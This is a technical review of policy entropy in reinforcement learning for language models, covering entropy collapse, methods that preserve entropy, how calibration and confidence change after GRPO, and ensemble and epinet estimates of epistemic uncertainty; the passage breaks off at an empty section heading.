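In the equation R = −a exp(H) + b, R is accuracy on validation problems, H is policy entropy, and a and b are positive constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, accuracy rises from 16 to 37 per cent as entropy falls from 1 nat to 0.5. It rises only another 13 points as entropy falls to zero, where exp(H) is 1 and accuracy reaches its maximum of b − a, or 50 per cent.

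For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three algorithms that calculate advantages differently produced the same curve, which suggests that the ceiling on accuracy depends mainly on the model and its training data. Cui and colleagues caution that researchers using other models, or data from other policies, have seen different patterns.

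The curve describes runs with no intervention to maintain entropy, so it does not show that a model must lose entropy to become more accurate. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. The model's entropy was 0.309, compared with 0.018 under plain GRPO, and its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4 per cent, compared with 45.0.

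A policy with low entropy can still perform well. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) compared six training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. The larger model trained with GTPO still solved 71.0 per cent of problems on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 71.8 per cent with GRPO and 36.0 per cent before training.

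### Does the covariance explanation hold up?

Cui and colleagues tested their formula on a 7-billion-parameter model, treating each complete answer as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger for easy problems, where the model's most likely answers are usually right.

Yu and colleagues found an even closer match when they compared successive checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from 11 training runs that did not fail. The covariance formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 transitions, with a median error of 12.7 per cent in the size of the change. However, they used the version of the formula that uses the actual logit changes, which follows from calculus alone and should hold for any small change, whatever caused it. The result shows that the approximation works between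 checkpoints, but not that advantages determine how the logits move.

The link to advantages needs stronger assumptions. Cui and colleagues base their remedies on the version of the formula for the natural policy gradient, although they acknowledge that developers rarely train language models with this method because it takes too much computation. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) also finds that the result depends on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues derive a more general formula in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which accounts for how updating one token can change the probabilities of others through shared parameters. The formula reduces to a simple relationship between advantage and log-probability only if these effects are absent or cancel out.

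In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested an estimate that does use advantages. They calculated how each sampled token should change entropy and added up these predictions over training. Across four combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between the running total and measured entropy ranged from 0.52 to 0.94. The estimate followed the general trend, though less reliably than the version based on actual logit changes.

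Researchers also disagree about which tokens do most to lower entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fall to the suppression of wrong reasoning, while Jin and colleagues attribute it to tokens with positive advantages. Likely tokens appear most often in samples, so rewarding samples mostly strengthens what the model already does, and penalising them mostly weakens it. Entropy was 0.015 when Jin and colleagues trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, compared with 0.884 when they used only tokens with zero or negative advantages. *EntroPIC* (2025) includes a proof of the same pattern. These results count against suppression as the main cause, but they are compatible with the covariance formula, in which the covariance is positive when likely tokens have high advantages.

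### When entropy rises instead

In some failed training runs, entropy rises instead of falling. YSS and colleagues studied two models with about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Gemma3, and deliberately chose settings in which training collapsed. They counted a run as collapsed if reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed down for at least 10. In all four combinations of model and dataset they examined, entropy rose sharply as reward collapsed.

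The researchers then left out updates from the individual tokens predicted to raise entropy most, and training stayed stable in all four cases for as long as they ran it. When they also left out updates predicted to lower entropy, training collapsed earlier than with no filter. On one mathematics dataset, the unfiltered Gemma model began to collapse after roughly 500 steps, and the model with both filters after about 250. Whether discarding updates helped therefore depended on which ones the researchers discarded.

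A developer cannot judge a run by its entropy alone. *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which low entropy reflected useful specialisation, and another in which entropy stayed high while accuracy rose and fell.

### Why low entropy is hard to escape

Suppose a teacher nearly always answers questions confidently, even when she is guessing. At her first school, bluffing always works and admitting uncertainty always fails. She admits uncertainty in one lesson in 50 at first, but repeated failure reduces that to one in 1,000. She then moves to a school where bluffing works only half the time and admitting uncertainty always works. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, bluffing now scores 0 on average and admitting uncertainty scores 1.

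If she learns by policy gradient, she hardly changes at first. The average update raises the log-odds of admitting uncertainty by 2ηp(1 − p), where p is the probability that she admits it and η is the learning rate. At p = 0.001 and η = 0.1, p rises by about 0.0000002. She would need about 5,100 average updates to admit uncertainty half the time, compared with about 280 if she had still been admitting it in one lesson in 50.

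Her failures do little to discourage bluffing, because the advantage compares an action's score with the policy's own average. She bluffs nearly all the time, so when the score for bluffing fell to almost zero, the average fell with it, and bluffing still looks about as good as usual. The policy has no separate record that bluffing used to work better, so she can't tell that the school has changed.

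Real training uses samples rather than exact averages, which makes progress uneven as well as slow. If a language model admits uncertainty in an average of one answer in 1,000, there is a 37 per cent chance that it will not do so even once in 1,000 answers, and fewer than 1 per cent of groups of eight answers will contain an example. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a theoretical result that low entropy also limits the size of the policy gradient, and *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) treats entropy collapse as a sign that learning has stalled.

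Petrenko and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. They also tried the reverse order. Models trained with GRPO on the first task lost most of their entropy, and they did much worse on the second task than models that had kept theirs.

### Methods that preserve entropy

The traditional remedy for falling entropy is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. Cui and colleagues found that small bonuses had little effect and a large one made entropy explode. One setting in between kept entropy stable but did not make the model more accurate than the alternatives. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point also stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* proposes a bonus that adjusts during training.

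Cui and colleagues then turned to the few tokens with extreme covariances. At the first step of one run, the top 0.02 per cent of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their first method, Clip-Cov, leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update. Their second, KL-Cov, keeps the highest-covariance tokens but penalises the model for moving their probabilities too far from those under the policy that generated the tokens. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) proposes a gentler version that reduces the weight of tokens according to how extreme their covariance is.

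Other methods change a safeguard called clipping. Developers often make several updates from one batch of answers, and clipping stops an update from changing a token's probability further once it has moved too far. A common limit is 20 per cent up or down. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise to about 0.012 before the limit applies, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28 per cent to give rare tokens more room. ADAPO, one of two methods that Petrenko and colleagues introduce, adjusts the upper limit between 20 and 32 per cent, raising it when entropy is below its starting level and lowering it when entropy is above.

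Their other method, REPO, changes the advantage itself:

A′(s, a) = A(s, a) − β(log π(a|s) + H)

This lowers the advantage of likely tokens and raises that of unlikely ones. In the simple covariance formula, it reduces the covariance by β times the variance of the log-probabilities. In the two-action example where the likely action is better, setting β to 0.72 keeps entropy constant but also makes both advantages zero, so the policy learns nothing. With only two actions, any small improvement must lower entropy because it makes the likelier action even more likely. A language model chooses among thousands of tokens in many contexts, so it can become more certain in some contexts and less certain in others. The researchers mainly tested REPO-R, a version that strengthens rewards for rare correct choices and, on average, softens penalties for rare wrong ones.

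Jin and colleagues reduce the weight of tokens with positive advantages when entropy falls below a target, and increase it again when entropy recovers.

| Method | What it changes | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clip-Cov (Cui and colleagues) | Leaves out some high-covariance tokens | Average accuracy of 50.3 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 45.8 with GRPO |
| KL-Cov (Cui and colleagues) | Penalises large changes to the highest-covariance tokens | 52.2 per cent in the same test, and more than ten times GRPO's entropy late in training |
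| ADAPO (Petrenko and colleagues) | Adjusts the upper clipping limit to control entropy | Steady entropy and higher scores than DAPO |
| REPO-R (Petrenko and colleagues) | Favours rare tokens when calculating advantages | Steady entropy, higher scores than GRPO, and better learning on a second task |
| Positive-advantage reweighting (Jin and colleagues) | Gives less weight to positive advantages when entropy is low | Entropy of 0.187, compared with 0.018 with GRPO, and accuracy of 45.7 per cent, compared with 45.0 |

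Some of the entropy loss may come from rounding. Petrenko and colleagues found that a common 16-bit number format, bfloat16, biases the measured change in a token's probability upward on average. Tokens whose probability is rising then reach the upper limit too soon, while those whose probability is falling reach the lower limit too late, which is the opposite of what DAPO is designed to do. After they corrected the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, entropy in a DAPO run rose instead of collapsing. They suggest that numerical errors caused some of the collapses others had reported.

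The gains in accuracy are less consistent than the gains in entropy. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy of the six methods on the 3-billion-parameter model. On the 7-billion-parameter model, Clip-Cov's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as its answers ran on until they hit the length limit. KL-Cov ranked first on the larger model but below GRPO on the smaller one. Each method was run only once at each model size, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

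Jin and colleagues also tried leaving out tokens with positive advantages at random, regardless of covariance. Average accuracy was 44.9 per cent, compared with 45.0 for Clip-Cov, but entropy was much lower, at 0.058 against 0.209. Petrenko and colleagues got their best AppWorld result from an older method, RLOO, with no explicit entropy control. RLOO makes only one update from each batch of fresh samples, and it lost much less entropy than GRPO. Their 32-billion-parameter model completed 79 per cent of the normal tasks and 71 per cent of the harder ones.

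### Exploring without randomness

All these methods keep a policy varied but don't identify where the agent lacks knowledge. An entropy bonus has the same weakness in the left-or-right tree. The teacher's trap also depends on her relying on chance to explore. She could escape it with a deterministic policy if she kept track of more than one hypothesis.

Suppose that when she arrives at the new school, she thinks it either works like the old one, where she now accepts that bluffing might fail 2 per cent of the time, or is different, and bluffing fails half the time. She gives the second possibility a probability of 1 per cent. A failed bluff is 25 times as likely if the school is different, so one failure raises that probability to 20 per cent, and a second in a row raises it to 86 per cent. Admitting uncertainty then has an expected score of about 0.73, compared with 0.13 for bluffing, so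 she switches. Two failures are enough to change her behaviour, which took thousands of policy-gradient updates before, even though her policy has zero entropy throughout.

An agent can also choose actions for the information they provide. It might try one with a slightly lower expected score because the result would show which hypothesis is right. It can choose which action to try by calculating the value of that information, and randomness doesn't help unless several actions are equally good.

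Low entropy therefore stops an agent from learning only if the agent relies on randomness to explore. The policy-gradient methods described here do rely on it, since they adjust one set of parameters and keep no list of competing hypotheses. So entropy and adaptability are strongly linked in practice, though they don't have to be. A teacher who always bluffed when it worked and admitted uncertainty when it didn't would also have zero entropy. She would be well adapted to her school, but she could adapt to another only if she noticed that her expectations had failed. The two-hypothesis calculation would not have helped her either if she had given zero probability to the school being different.

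## What falling entropy does to an agent's warning signals

If training makes an agent decisive only in situations it has practised, high entropy could warn that it has entered an unfamiliar one. Experiments give this idea some support, but the signal is weak, and in one direct test it was weaker at the end of training than near the start. In language models, reinforcement learning tends to raise the probability they give to both their wrong and right answers, though falling entropy is only one possible reason.

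### Does entropy stay high in unfamiliar states?

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, assume that the best behaviour is usually not random, so training should lower policy entropy in the states an agent visits. They expected entropy to stay higher in states the agent never visits, because training does not lower it there in the same way. The agent could then treat a state as unfamiliar whenever its policy entropy in that state exceeds a threshold.

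Lowering the entropy threshold for a warning catches more unfamiliar states but also raises more false alarms. Suppose a policy's entropy is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 nats in three familiar states, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in three unfamiliar ones. A threshold of 0.4 catches two of the unfamiliar states and raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.15 catches all three but raises two false alarms. Plotting the share of unfamiliar states caught against the share of familiar states flagged, for every threshold, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve is called the AUROC, or often just AUC. Here the unfamiliar state has the higher entropy in six of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67.

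Sedlmeier and colleagues tested their hypothesis in CoinRun, where the agent has to reach a coin at the far right of each level. They trained 40 policies, each on four levels, and kept only the eight that reached the maximum return. They then compared each policy's entropy on images from its training levels with its entropy on images from new levels. Entropy fell during training, as they expected, but after the last of 150 updates it separated new levels from familiar ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.76 (median 0.63). Copies of the same policies saved after the first update scored 0.71 to 0.78 (median 0.74). Three standard novelty detectors, which use only the images and not the policy, had medians between 0.65 and 0.69.

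The researchers suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later concentrates on those that help it play. A strange background might then shift the action probabilities of an early policy but not those of a later one. If this is right, training discards some of the information needed for a warning.

The gap could have other causes. A policy that plays new levels well should have low entropy there too, so a lower AUROC could be a sign of success, although four training levels are probably too few to produce such a policy. The early policies' scores are also doubtful support for the original hypothesis. After one update, a policy has hardly lowered its entropy anywhere, so its scores may only reflect visual differences between the four training levels and the others. The sample is also small and excludes the 32 policies that did not master their training levels,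 which might have shown a different pattern.

An agent won't necessarily make a mistake in an unfamiliar state. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied a specific mistake in the same game. They trained an agent with the coin always at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places, where it tended to ignore the coin and head for the right-hand wall. The agent could ask an expert for its next move whenever its action probabilities looked uncertain, judged by entropy or one of four similar measures. This worked better than never asking, but significantly worse than asking equally often at random moments. The agent asked mostly at the wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin.

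To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained separate programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. A program given the game's images asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A program given only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. The researchers concluded that those features do not represent the coin. During training the agent could collect every coin by heading right, so it did not need to register where the coin was. Without that information, no measure calculated from its action probabilities can react to a misplaced coin, however high the policy's entropy is.

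### Calibration and how to measure it

It is hard to tell which questions are unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the internet, so researchers more often ask whether its confidence matches its accuracy. Confidence can mean the probability the model assigns to its answer or a percentage it writes out. A model is well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

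Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. To calculate it, one sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. The table works through an invented example with 100 answers.

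| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| All | 100 | 68 | 0.68 | – | 0.130 |

This model is overconfident in every group, but its confidence is still informative because accuracy rises with it. Another model could get the same 68 answers right and give every answer a confidence of 0.68. Its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

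For a warning signal, AUROC matters more than calibration. If confidence is too high for every answer, an operator can compensate by raising the threshold below which a person checks the answer. But no threshold helps if right and wrong answers get the same confidence scores.

### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems. On problems from a 2024 competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the standard deviation of its confidence fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, which left less room for doubtful answers to stand out.

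The next table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with confidence based on token probabilities. Positive calibration error (PCE) measures calibration error only in groups where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0 per cent | 60.4 per cent |
| ECE | 0.311 | 0.248 |
| PCE | 0.312 | 0.362 |
| AUROC | 0.796 | 0.749 |

ECE improved although the model became more confident, because its accuracy also rose. PCE got worse. PCE could never exceed ECE under the formula that Ma and colleagues give, so they presumably averaged it over only the overconfident groups. The AUROC for token probabilities fell only modestly, so they still gave a useful warning after training. The AUROC for the confidence that the model stated in words was lower from the start, and it fell from 0.609 to 0.532, little better than chance.

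Reinforcement learning does not always create the overconfidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen3 models to reason about a question and then choose an answer from a list. Before the researchers trained them, the models gave their chosen option a probability above 0.99 in about 95 to 100 per cent of samples, and GRPO hardly changed this. On a test of common-sense reasoning, GRPO lowered the largest model's ECE from 0.168 to 0.148, mainly by making more of its answers correct. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on the correct options, lowered ECE to 0.060, but its accuracy was 81.3 per cent, against 83.8 per cent for GRPO. The fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first, which may explain part of the difference.

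### Is entropy or the reward responsible?

Entropy collapse might make a model overconfident, or a reward that counts only correctness might cause both the collapse and the overconfidence. Suppose a model's evidence gives answer A a 60 per cent chance of being right and answer B a 40 per cent chance. Always choosing A earns an average reward of 0.6, while choosing each answer in proportion to its chance earns 0.52. The reward therefore favours a policy with zero entropy, even though the evidence remains uncertain. That policy gives A a probability of 1, which is overconfident if read as a belief that A is right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) makes the related point that a reward for correctness alone encourages models to guess when they are uncertain.

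Ma and colleagues offer a proof that such a reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. This is one of many best policies, because a model that alternates between two correct solutions earns just as much. The reward alone therefore does not force a model to give up variety among correct solutions, although the updates that lower entropy may.

Jin and colleagues trained their mathematics model with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, keeping the reward for correctness the same. A positive coefficient rewards entropy and a negative one penalises it. They compared the average log-probability per token in right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher values. After plain GRPO, both values were higher and the gap between them was smaller. These effects were strongest with the negative coefficient and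 weakened as the coefficient rose, as did the loss of entropy. Jin and colleagues call this a "potential correlation".

The experiment shows that the correctness reward alone does not determine how confident a model becomes, since all four runs shared it. It is weaker evidence on whether lower entropy damages the warning signal, because the measure of confidence is almost the same thing as entropy. When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average log-probability of its tokens is minus its entropy, so one rises as the other falls.

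The narrower gap is more interesting, but it is ambiguous because log-probabilities cannot rise above zero. If right and wrong responses average −0.2 and −0.4, and both values shrink to a tenth, the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but every right response could still rank above every wrong one. The AUROC would show whether the ranking had worsened, but not why, because the entropy coefficient affects both what the model learns and how random it is. A more direct test would compare models with equal entropy that were trained on different rewards.

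*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested rewards that depend on both correctness and confidence, and found that those favouring overconfidence or underconfidence tended to produce the bias they favoured.

A sound reward can also fail because of how the algorithm processes it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast chance events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability. In a simulation with 20 categories of event, GRPO nevertheless pushed the forecasts to 1 or 99 per cent, the most extreme values available. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, against 0.005 or less for two other algorithms and for a version of GRPO that did not divide by the standard deviation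 of the group's rewards. When Qwen3-4B forecast the results of real gene-perturbation experiments, ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO and at most 0.040 with the alternatives.

A small example shows how the division causes this. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance, and the model samples forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The standard deviation of the three rewards is 0.12 if the event happens and 0.28 if it does not. Dividing by these numbers magnifies both the gain and the penalty from forecasting too high, since both numbers are below 1, but it magnifies the gain more.

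| Forecast | Average advantage without the division | Average advantage with the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.005 | −0.53 |
| 0.7 | 0.017 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | −0.012 | 0.45 |

The division gives the highest forecast the largest advantage, which the true probability would otherwise have, and this bias grows as the policy shifts towards higher forecasts. This depends on the outcome varying by chance. For a mathematics problem with one right answer, the division mainly changes how much weight the problem gets in training, so it is unlikely to explain Ma and colleagues' results.

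The forecasting task also shows that a policy can have low entropy without being overconfident. The best policy always forecasts 70 per cent for an event with a 70 per cent chance, so it has zero entropy and perfect calibration. GRPO produced overconfidence even with a reward that favours true probabilities, so a correctness-only reward is not the only possible cause. In ordinary training on mathematics, the two causes probably work together. The updates that lower entropy increase misplaced confidence, and the reward does not penalise it.

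### Uncertainty about tokens and about answers

The entropy of a model's tokens can differ greatly from its uncertainty about the answer. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) defines answer entropy by sampling many responses to a question, grouping them by final answer, and computing the entropy of the groups' shares. If seven of ten responses give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 18, answer entropy is 0.80 nats.

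A model that words its solution in a hundred ways but always answers 42 has high token entropy and zero answer entropy. Another model might use its first token to choose between two methods with equal probability, then write the remaining 499 tokens with certainty and reach a different answer by each method. Its token entropy averages only 0.0014 nats, but its answer entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers.

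Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average token entropy while lowering its answer entropy, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found for some models in *The Invisible Leash*. Average token entropy can also fall while tokens with very high entropy become more common, as happened in one stretch of training described in *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025). *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that training mainly changed the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain. The set of tokens in the most uncertain fifth changed little, with an overlap of more than 86 per cent between the original and trained models.

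Reinforcement learning also weakens answer entropy, which looks like the better warning because a model that keeps reaching different answers is plainly unreliable. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per question from two small models and found that answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, even on questions that the original models almost never solved. On those questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. Anyone who took agreement between samples as a sign of accuracy would trust those wrong answers more after training.

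The loss of variety can also stop a model from finding right answers that it could find before training. On a puzzle about counting legs, Wu and colleagues' trained model solved 28 per cent of questions on the first attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the original model. With 1,024 attempts per question, the trained model solved 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the original.

The probability of the final answer token has a different weakness. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option, the model switched to that option in at least 92 per cent of cases and still gave its choice a probability close to 1. The final token's probability therefore reflects how clearly the preceding text points to an answer, even when that text is about a different question.

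Ma and colleagues instead define confidence as the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. But a product of 0.98 over 1,000 tokens would require a typical token probability of 0.99998, so their reported values presumably cover a shorter stretch of text or are averages per token. Confidence figures from different experiments are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers calculated them in the same way.

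### Why keeping entropy high is not enough

Methods that prevent entropy collapse preserve variety. Across Jin and colleagues' four coefficients, entropy during training had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the diversity of the model's wording, on a scale where 1 means the two always rise and fall together.

The same researchers also measured entropy on the prompt text. During training it fell further on competition mathematics, which resembled the training data, than on an instruction-following test. This is roughly the pattern that Sedlmeier and colleagues predicted for familiar and unfamiliar states. But across three mathematics benchmarks, the rank correlation between a prompt's entropy and the model's accuracy on it averaged only 0.07. Entropy can therefore reflect how closely a prompt resembles the training data while barely predicting which problems the model will get wrong.

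An entropy bonus does not fix this because, like the Boltzmann policy, it does not account for how much evidence the agent has. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), a paper on automated theorem proving, explains that the bonus makes actions with similar rewards similarly probable. If an agent has tried two equally good actions ten thousand times each in one state, the bonus keeps its entropy there at 0.693 nats, the maximum for two actions. In a state the agent has never visited, its network might estimate the two actions' values at 9 and 1, which would give an entropy of about 0.003 nats with a bonus coefficient of 1. An alarm triggered by high entropy would therefore go off in the familiar state but not in the new one.

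When a method holds entropy at a target, the developer chooses the average level, so a steady reading of 0.3 nats mostly reflects that choice. Differences in entropy between inputs may still be informative, but raising the average does not make them more accurate.

Judging whether entropy is too low requires comparing it with actual outcomes. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare a model's entropy on its own text with its log loss on human text, which is the average negative log-probability it assigns to what people wrote. The two should match. They found that models without instruction tuning had too much entropy, and that the excess grew as their text got longer. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowered entropy but increased log loss, and the largest models ended up with too little entropy.

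A biased coin shows why the comparison needs outside data. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the model's log loss is also 0.325. If it lands heads only seven times in ten, the log loss is 0.765 and the model is badly overconfident, but its entropy is still 0.325.

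## Estimating uncertainty about the value of actions

If an agent stores several value estimates for an action, each compatible with its data, disagreement among them can indicate that it knows little about that action. An agent that stores only one estimate can't make this comparison. Many methods use this idea, and some robots now use such disagreement to reject risky actions. This works fairly well when an agent lacks experience, but disagreement doesn't reveal an error that every estimate shares.

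### Five estimates for two actions

Suppose an agent has trained five value networks separately, and they give these estimates for two actions.

| Action | Estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 5, 6, 5 | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 4 |
| B | 12, 9, −10, 11, 8 | 6 | 8.1 | −2.1 | −10 |

An agent that ranks actions by their mean estimate chooses B. If it first subtracts one standard deviation from each mean, it chooses A, and subtracting as little as 0.14 of a standard deviation is enough. A majority vote favours B by four networks to one, because the vote doesn't reflect how low the fifth network's estimate for B is.

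The disagreement alone does not determine what the agent should do. An agent that is still learning might try B to find out whether the −10 is right, while a cautious agent would avoid B. Thompson sampling would choose a network at random and act on its estimates, so it would take B four times in five. This makes sense only if the agent can recover from a bad result.

### Ensembles and dropout

Training five separate networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, reduced this by giving one network several "heads", which share its lower layers but produce their own value estimates. Each head can learn from its own random share of the agent's experience, so the agent stores flags with each memory to record which heads may use it. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a head at random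 and follows its estimates until the episode ends.

With ten heads, the agent ran about 20 per cent slower than an ordinary DQN agent. Across 49 Atari games, it reached human-level scores 30 per cent faster on average. The researchers also tested it on long chains of states with the main reward at the far end. It still performed well as the chains grew longer, but a version that picked a new head at every step did not, because it kept changing direction.

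Dropout needs only one network. During training, it switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which helps to prevent overfitting. If the agent leaves dropout on afterwards and runs the network several times on the same input, the outputs vary, and some researchers treat the spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. This method needs less memory than an ensemble, but the agent still has to run the network many times for each decision.

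Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that copying every observation in the training data many times does not change the spread of predictions that dropout produces at a fixed rate. Five heads in ten coin tosses would therefore produce the same spread as 500 heads in 1,000, although the larger sample removes nearly all the epistemic uncertainty. Adjusting the dropout rate to the data helps, but does not guarantee how quickly the spread will shrink.

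An ensemble or a dropout network can also estimate aleatoric uncertainty if it outputs a variance as well as a mean. Following the law of total variance, Charpentier and colleagues use the average of the predicted variances as the aleatoric part and the variance of the predicted means as the epistemic part. If each of the five networks predicted that chance alone would give B's return a variance of 9, the aleatoric part would be 9 and the epistemic part 66.

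In practice, ignorance and randomness are harder to separate. Networks that learn from different small samples of a noisy game will disagree partly because of the noise. *Ensemble-MIX* (2025), which trains several agents in the same environment, acknowledges that its measure of disagreement reflects both ignorance and the randomness of the other agents' behaviour.

Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of just the average. This distribution describes the randomness of the returns, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For a fair coin that pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the prediction approaches half its weight on 0 and half on 1, and stays there however many more tosses the agent sees. A posterior for the coin's probability of heads would instead narrow towards 0.5. Osband and colleagues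 point out that only the posterior measures what the agent has yet to learn.

### Randomised priors and epinets

If an agent has never found a reward, all the networks in its ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, so their predictions agree even in states the agent has never visited. To prevent this, Osband and colleagues (2018) add a fixed random network, called the "prior", to each member of the ensemble. Each member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of its fixed network and a trainable one, and training adjusts only the trainable network until the sum fits the data.

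Suppose the true value of a familiar state is 5, and two priors give it values of 3 and −2. The trainable parts learn to output 2 and 7, so both sums equal 5. In a state far from the data, the trainable parts have not learned to offset the priors. If the priors are again 3 and −2 and the trainable parts output roughly zero, the two predictions are about 3 and −2, and the agent can use their disagreement as a measure of its uncertainty. The researchers prove that this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior for linear models with normally distributed noise, but they do not prove this for deep networks.

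They tested the method with ensembles of 20 networks on grids of up to 60 rows. The agent drops one row per step and must choose correctly in every row to earn the reward, so only one of the 2ᴺ possible sequences succeeds in a grid with N rows. Each correct step also carries a small penalty. Ensembles without priors did better than random exploration, but only those with priors could solve the large grids. In another test, where the agent had to swing a pole upright and balance it, the ensemble with priors was the only one of four methods to earn any positive reward.

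An ensemble of very large networks is expensive even if the heads share layers. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, instead attach a small network, the epinet, to a single large one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the large network's usual output for input x, φ(x) is a set of its internal features, and z is a list of random numbers. The epinet σ is a small network that contains its own fixed random prior. To measure epistemic uncertainty, one draws several values of z and sees how much the output changes. Only the epinet has to run again for each z.

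The researchers judge such methods by how well they predict several outcomes together. These joint predictions can separate ignorance from chance, as they did for the coins. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using less computation than two such networks. This tested image recognition rather than the choice of actions, but *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes how an agent can use an epinet for Thompson sampling.

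### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass. Besides its prediction m, it outputs three numbers, ν, α and β, which describe a probability distribution over the true mean and the amount of noise. The two uncertainties follow directly:

aleatoric variance = β/(α − 1)

epistemic variance = β/(ν(α − 1))

The number ν works like a count of observations. With α = 3 and β = 8, the aleatoric variance is 4. The epistemic variance is 8 when ν is 0.5 and 0.04 when ν is 100.

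However, ν is itself a prediction and can be wrong. Training usually includes a penalty for high evidence when the prediction misses its target, but this penalty cannot apply to situations missing from the data. Charpentier and colleagues used a version called PostNet, which estimates how common similar states were in training and uses that as the evidence. It then mixes the learned prediction with a deliberately vague prior with the weight of one observation. With evidence of 99, the learned prediction gets 99 per cent of the weight, and with evidence of 0.01 it gets 1 per cent, so the output becomes vague far from the data.

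### Passing uncertainty back to earlier steps

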